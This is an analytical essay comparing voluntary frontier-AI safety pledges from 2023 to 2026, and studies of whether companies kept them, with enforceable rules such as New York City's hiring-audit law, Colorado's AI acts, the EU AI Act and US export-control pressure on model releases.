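| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first, later 20 | "commit not to develop or deploy" a model if its risks stay too high | Fairly high on process, but each company sets its own limits | A published framework, due by February 2025 |
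| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Six US companies, with the White House | "Morally binding", in President Trump's words | Low at first. Dates followed in December. | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | "Commit" or "committed", nine times | Moderate. Names shutdown mechanisms, sets no dates. | No body to monitor it |
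| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Several developers, including Google and OpenAI | AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Low. Ten general principles. | None announced |

The first of these pledges, a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, is slightly older than the Bletchley Declaration. Seven companies agreed to it in July 2023, eight more joined that September and Apple followed in 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is quite specific in places. Companies promise to limit access to a model's weights to staff who need it for their jobs, and to test new models for their ability to help with biological weapons or to copy themselves. Other promises are vaguer, such as "advancing privacy", which almost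 any company could claim to do. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not undo them.

The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, repeats the White House list almost item by item and adds to it. Each company has to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it cannot, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That is much stronger than anything in the Declaration, but each company chooses its own thresholds, which is an obvious weakness. Still, publishing the thresholds lets outsiders see how much risk a company considers tolerable, and the companies accepted that outsiders should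 be able to tell when one has been crossed.

Governments also made agreements at Seoul, where officials worked out frameworks for promoting innovation while managing risk, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The companies' text deserves more attention because it gave named organisations a task and a deadline.

President Trump announced the Joint Commitment after meeting with the heads of the AI companies. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points cover internal controls and outside audits. Companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop a model from hacking into other systems. An independent committee of each company's board would review the company's progress. Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, and "morally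 binding" has no legal meaning.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

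The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland in September 2026. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that holds conferences on international affairs, published them on 4 December after confidential discussions among companies, academics and officials. The principles require that humans always remain in control of AI. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether they are binding. It is hard to see how they could be legally binding, since a charity cannot make law and no regulator is responsible for applying them.

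The newer pledges have gained more in precision than in obligation or delegation. None creates a legal duty. The Joint Commitment moves slightly towards delegation by bringing in auditors, but each company hires its own.

### What the Paris Declaration adds

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the closest of these texts to a successor to Bletchley, because governments signed it and it deals with frontier models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. It assigns some promises to developers and others to policymakers, whereas Bletchley assigned all its resolutions to "we", so it is easier to tell who has broken a promise.

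Developers commit to build mechanisms for shutting a model down wherever it is within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers a period that outside tests before release would miss, and a company with no such mechanism would clearly be in breach. Developers also commit to disclose their models' known risks. Governments commit to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Britain made this fairly specific commitment nine days before its MPs complained that whistleblowers at AI companies have too little protection.

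Other passages commit the signatories to much less than they appear to. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no independent evaluation could say that this is its existing practice. All signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. On incidents, the parties merely see value in better reporting and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

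The text sets no deadlines and does not require the parties to report on what they have done. They do agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If the repository is created, outsiders will be able to see which parties contribute to it.

### Breadth against firmness

The governments that signed in Paris were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, all of which had accepted the Seoul commitments. The nine companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as smaller firms such as Synthesia, which makes AI video.

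Firmer commitments seem to attract fewer signatories. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley, probably in large part because the declaration committed them to so little. Only nine signed a text with firmer commitments. A government that does not want independent evaluators in its companies' laboratories will not sign a text that provides for them.

But firmness isn't the only thing that affects which countries sign. China, absent from the Seoul declaration, joined the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign. How demanding each text was doesn't explain these choices. Companies also signed alongside heads of government at Seoul, unlike at Bletchley, so comparing the two lists of signatories can't isolate the effect of the wording.

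The Seoul commitments fit the trade-off even less well. They contain the strongest single promise in the table, to hold back a dangerous model, yet 20 competing companies from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and the Gulf accepted it, while governments could barely agree to keep talking. One explanation is that a strong promise is easy to make if nobody can check it and the company decides when it applies. Companies would then face the difficulty later, when they have to keep the promise.

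The Joint Commitment has only six members, all American. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which Duball lists as xAI) did not. A government that wants shutdown mechanisms at every leading developer would therefore have to rely on several overlapping texts, each worded differently. No Chinese developer signed either text.

### Scores for the White House commitments

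Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check on whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Each of the 16 companies scored one point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 gave evidence that it had met it, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

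Companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, the most recent company to join, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
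| Testing by trying to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still good. Most of them already belonged to the steering committee of an industry group that sets standards for labelling content, so they had their own reasons to label it.

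The study gives two values for the bottom score only because it is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analytics company, which is listed among the companies with zero in one passage but has full marks in a table of results. Ten or eleven of the 16 companies therefore published nothing that satisfied the scorers about how they protect their model weights. This is worrying, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. But silence is easier to excuse on this commitment than on any other, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met every indicator, so the others could presumably say something without giving much away.

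The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. The first seven companies to join the commitments also did better than the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain this, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later companies did little or no model development, so a promise to guard unreleased weights made little sense for them. A low score for such a company reflects as badly on the White House, which asked every company for essentially the same thing, as on the company.

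### Does publishing count as sharing?

Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited this material under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they thought required sharing more than a company makes public.

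Meta has a better case than the score implies. The commitment is only to "work toward" information sharing among companies and governments. The one definite promise under that heading is to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards, and all 16 companies had done so by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House text, such a forum "can" help its members exchange information about new dangers, which does not commit any of them to doing so. Governments and competitors can also read a document on a public website.

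On balance, though, the researchers' reading is better. The White House made public reporting a separate commitment, so the commitment to share information would add almost nothing if publication satisfied both. Sharing is also most valuable for information that a company would be unwise to publish, such as a new way around a model's safeguards.

Meta received three of the four points for information sharing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the fourth, for sharing with government, because they had agreements that let the US institute test their models directly. That point would have raised Meta's overall score only from 67 to 70 per cent.

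Salesforce, a business software company, had a weaker claim. It cited its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers gave it no credit, which seems right. But they may have been too strict with other companies on the same commitment. Under the White House text, a company can either set up rewards for finding flaws in its AI or add AI to an existing bounty programme. The study scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so Google, Amazon, Meta, Adobe and Inflection each got half marks for a commitment they may have fully kept.

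The rubric could be generous too. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child protection organisations, although the study notes that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues admit they are unsure whether a commitment as vague as "protecting children" means anything. A total of 53 per cent therefore means that, for nearly half the indicators, a fairly careful search of the companies' own publications found no adequate evidence that they had kept their promises, not that they broke 47 per cent of them.

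### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, at least initially, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, graded the original 16 companies when the deadline passed. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

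By then, more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows 12 with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both of these as failures, for a total of eight. It also notes that none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, though most of the eight were from elsewhere.

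So 60 per cent of the companies eventually published a safety framework, the one step that anybody could easily verify. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. A criterion scored zero if the framework never mentioned it and 100 per cent if it was dealt with as well as possible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

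The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI's was slightly lower, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent. The framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third at 24 per cent, but SaferAI helped write it, as disclosed in the study.

These very low scores are misleading on their own. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. The companies never promised at Seoul to meet it. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all 12 documents would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the best passages would earn 75 per cent and the median company earned 20. Appointing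 a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such a post in any detail.

Two of the findings show that the frameworks are weaker than the Seoul commitment they were supposed to carry out. At Seoul the companies agreed to set thresholds that outsiders could check, but every framework scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold. Under most of the frameworks, however, the company "may consider" pausing development or will do so "as appropriate", and it is unclear who would make the final decision.

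xAI is the clearest case of a company not doing what its own framework said. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's test results, although its framework promised to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above them. The final version, which xAI released the following month, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why, and a draft is not yet a promise. But an outsider who wanted to know whether xAI had crossed its own line could no longer find the line.

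### Promises to pause

By 2026 larger companies were also revising their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade the leading developers. In July 2026 its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

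This did not necessarily break the Seoul commitments. The text allows a company to change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publicly explains the change and its reasons. A company may have good reasons, since a threshold written in 2023 could turn out to measure the wrong ability, or a rule could prove impossible to apply. However, the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks does not become outdated in the same way, and a company that raises the level it calls intolerable each time a model gets close follows the wording of that promise but defeats its purpose. Stelling and colleagues, who looked at earlier revisions, found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. The lack of justification is closer to a breach than the weakening itself, because the text allows changes only if companies explain them.

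The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a C-plus and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and argued that inadequate safety is a global problem because these three companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents, which the companies could supplement through a survey.

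These grades call for some caution, because the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns. All three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, because its customers decide how to deploy them and can add safeguards to suit their use. That is a reasonable point about deployment, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework, was still on METR's list of companies without one. DeepSeek also failed, but it never joined the Seoul commitments and so had no such promise to break.

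### Behaviour that scores cannot reach

All of these assessments depend mainly on what companies disclose, so they can catch a missing framework or a vague threshold but reveal much less about what happens inside a company. A careful developer will score badly if it publishes little, and a good policy team may help a careless developer score well. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores could be too high or too low, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. Their criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch anything.

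Rankings change with the choice of evidence. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's in the SaferAI study, 21 per cent to 20, because Meta set out concrete scenarios of how its models might cause harm. AI Lab Watch, which also took other safety practices into account, had given Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. These results could both be right, since SaferAI measured promises in a document and AI Lab Watch included more of what the companies do. Comparing promises with conduct matters most for judging whether companies keep their word, but there is little evidence for that comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice, but its reviewers also saw that practice mostly from outside.

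It is even harder to know what the pledges caused. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, but this also advertises the models, so they might have done it anyway. Seven leading developers had published safety policies before Bletchley, and some of them would surely have kept doing so without the Seoul commitments. The pledge is more likely to have made a difference to smaller companies such as Cohere and Naver, which were under less public pressure. Their frameworks scored 8 and 10 per cent, so they may have written them because they had said they would, and done little more.

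As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they have done about each part and what they have changed because of the commitment. Anthropic already keeps a public page that pairs its commitments with its actions. A company's account of its own motives would hardly settle the matter, but it would give an auditor or a journalist a specific claim to check.

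### The first deadlines under the Joint Commitment

The newest pledge, the Joint Commitment, will soon provide such claims. The White House published dates for it on 3 December 2026, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

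By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will also "aim to hold" a first review by an independent committee of its board. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding. Stan more accurately calls the pledges voluntary, and LaCasse agrees that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

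Setting dates is a real improvement on Bletchley, where the governments said only that they looked forward to meeting again. On New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask six named companies who their auditor is. The answers will not reveal much about safety for some time, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The scope of the controls is also unsettled. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, notes that the "key areas" the companies must monitor are not yet fully defined. A company could therefore meet every deadline without giving its auditor anything definite to check.

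## Do enforceable AI rules do better?

Enforceable rules sometimes do better, but passing one doesn't guarantee that it will take effect or that companies will comply. New York City has had a law on hiring software in force since July 2023, but few employers visibly comply with it. Colorado repealed a broader law before it took effect, and the European Union has postponed a large part of its AI Act. The fastest result came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, even though the government's scheme for checking new models was officially voluntary.

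### New York City's hiring audits

The Blueprint asks organisations to compare a system's results across groups and publish what they find. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, a year before the Blueprint, requires something similar of employers that use covered tools to screen candidates. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

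The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) explains with an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result and notifying candidates, although other discrimination laws still apply.

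For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

That 5 per cent cannot fairly be compared with the 60 per cent of companies that eventually published a safety framework under the voluntary Seoul commitments. The Seoul companies had all agreed that the commitments applied to them, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the New York law covers. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law might therefore cover only one of two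 employers that use identical software.

Employers make that judgement themselves. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which is true. A binding law can evidently leave the people it governs as much discretion as the Blueprint's "where appropriate" does.

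The law also gives an employer with a bad audit a reason to hide it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to the study. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. This could be because the tools are fair or because employers publish only good results.

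In a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers spent hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers knew of no public collection of audits run by the city. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

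Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. It also rejects 30 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 130 women, and the ratio falls to about 0.65. This example is invented and extreme, but when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that the audited tools could often violate the rule.

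The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32.

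The law was weak, and the department also enforced it badly. Wright and colleagues point out that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively and gave job seekers no right to sue. But the department didn't need a subpoena to read summaries on public websites, and it failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that staff should interview employers and see tools demonstrated where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make a list of their hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens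 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees. These changes will affect the employers that posted nothing only if the department starts to challenge their claims that the law doesn't cover them.

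One company told the researchers that it had chosen not to use these tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, though it uses them elsewhere. No private company is known to have switched off a tool because of the Blueprint.

### Colorado's law, repealed before it applied

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, whose definition of algorithmic discrimination resembles the Blueprint's, would have required companies to take steps to prevent such discrimination, while New York asked employers only to measure disparities. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) calls the Colorado law the first comprehensive US statute on the subject. The law covered high-risk systems in education, employment, financial services, health care and housing.

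Colorado's AI law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states that had them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order singled out.

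On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination designed to advance diversity. Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued.

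The timing suggests that federal pressure helped end Colorado's law. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law. That report overlooks this case, although the department joined xAI's lawsuit rather than starting its own. But Colorado had postponed the law before Trump signed the order, and efforts to amend it were already under way when xAI sued. The replacement then passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Given those majorities, the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun.

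The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, imposes its duties from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sets them out. A company that uses a covered tool must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. That person can then ask for their data, correct factual errors and request "meaningful human review". These are recognisably the Blueprint's protections on notice, explanation and human alternatives. The act also settles how courts should divide fault between the developer of a discriminatory tool and the company using it, which business critics complained the Blueprint left open.

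PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new act moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is fair for individual applicants, but the act is a retreat on discrimination, which Colorado now leaves mostly to older laws. A woman who is refused a loan will learn what part the tool played in her own case but not whether it rejects women more often than men, so she may never suspect that she has a claim.

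Companies will find the Colorado act harder to avoid than New York's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer cannot avoid the act by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview. But people can correct only the facts behind scores, predictions or opinions. California rules that take effect on the same day go further, offering either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. However, they do not apply if someone with the knowledge and authority to change the tool's decision properly reviews it first.

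Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new act, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. He has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later, and asked for at least twelve more months. The objection is reasonable, and tenants' advocates could make the same one about the Blueprint. The Chamber had wanted voluntary frameworks for AI, but here it asked for a written commitment.

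The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July, a federal proposal still singled out the old Colorado law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The order also did not stop other states, which introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, though the bills were narrower. California and New York had already passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the largest models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack. These laws are closer to the Declaration's concerns than to the Blueprint's.

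### The EU's two timetables

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, covers the subjects of both documents. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, come closest to a binding version of the Blueprint. They address data quality, human oversight and testing, and give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Its rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" are closer to the Declaration. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risk, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

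The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but as of December 2026 most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the main ones from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. A rejected job applicant in Paris therefore has to wait at least another year for protections that the White House recommended for Americans in 2022. The Act's bans, for instance on most uses of emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025.

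For the most capable models, the Act fills several gaps that British MPs found in their own country's arrangements. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But those powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use them.

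The Act also relies on a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they are meeting its duties. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike a company that ignores the Blueprint, Meta still has to satisfy the law in some other way. The code is probably the best use of a non-binding text in any of the five cases, because experts can revise it as models change while the Act's duties stay the same.

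### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

The US government reached a similar combination of voluntary and compulsory measures in a much stranger way. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

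Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will not treat the next request as optional, regardless of the order's wording.

No other rule here is nearly as fast. The British institute spent weeks negotiating to keep its access to new models, and New York's department struggled to get telephone calls meant for it. But a power can be effective without being a good rule. A company can read Local Law 144 to find out what an audit must contain, whereas by early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders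 therefore cannot check whether the government treats competitors alike, or whether it stops dangerous models and lets safe ones through, and companies cannot prepare for a standard they haven't seen.

The episode also suggests that the three scales of obligation, precision and delegation do not fully predict a framework's effect. As written, the framework scores close to zero for obligation, but it was the only one of the five that made a leading developer take a model off the market.

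### A treaty with no inspector

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only those that also ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

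A country that ratifies the treaty is legally bound to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, make sure people can challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights, and have a process for assessing risks. But it has wide discretion over how to meet these duties. For private companies, it may apply the treaty's provisions directly or take "other appropriate measures". It need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, an exception much like the one critics attacked in the Blueprint.

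The AI treaty has weak enforcement between countries. Governments report to a conference of the parties and are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. No international inspector can examine a model or fine a government. The treaty adds no court, though a victim may still be able to go to a national court, or to the European Court of Human Rights if the facts also breach the older human rights convention.

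The convention on AI safety that British MPs proposed in November 2026 would have to deal with this problem and a harder one. A human rights treaty can do some good even if only willing countries join, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model needs the countries where the leading developers are. Neither the United States nor China was among the nine governments that signed even the non-binding Paris Declaration on AI safety and security the same month.

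### Duty, access, sanction and durability

| Rule | Clear duty | Inspector with access | Sanction | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Clear on what to audit, unclear on who must | A city department, long passive | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Fairly clear on notice and review | The attorney general; companies must keep records for three years | A consumer protection case, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | Replaced a law that never applied |
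| EU AI Act | Detailed | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Fines, and withdrawal of a model | High-risk duties postponed |
| US release controls | No published standard | The government, before release | Withdrawal of a model | Depends on the administration |
| Council of Europe convention | Broad | None | None between countries | Countries can withdraw after giving notice |

Regulators' access matters more than the size of the penalty. Many employers would worry about a fine of $1,500 a day if they expected anyone to check, whereas Google would not worry about losing 3 per cent of its turnover if the Commission never looked at a model. Access is also useless if regulators lack the skill to interpret what they find, as the department's 32 reviews showed.

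Making a rule last is harder, because demanding rules attract opponents. Nobody sued to stop the Blueprint, since it was non-binding, but xAI challenged Colorado's law in court before anyone had been fined under it. Local Law 144 may have lasted partly because it requires so little. But the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which dates from 1976, shows that a useful rule can survive. It requires lenders to do something specific and fairly inexpensive, and it lets refused applicants sue.

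Local Law 144 and the two Colorado acts did not give people that last power. New York relies on one city department for enforcement, and Colorado relies on its attorney general, who has said he will enforce leniently at first.
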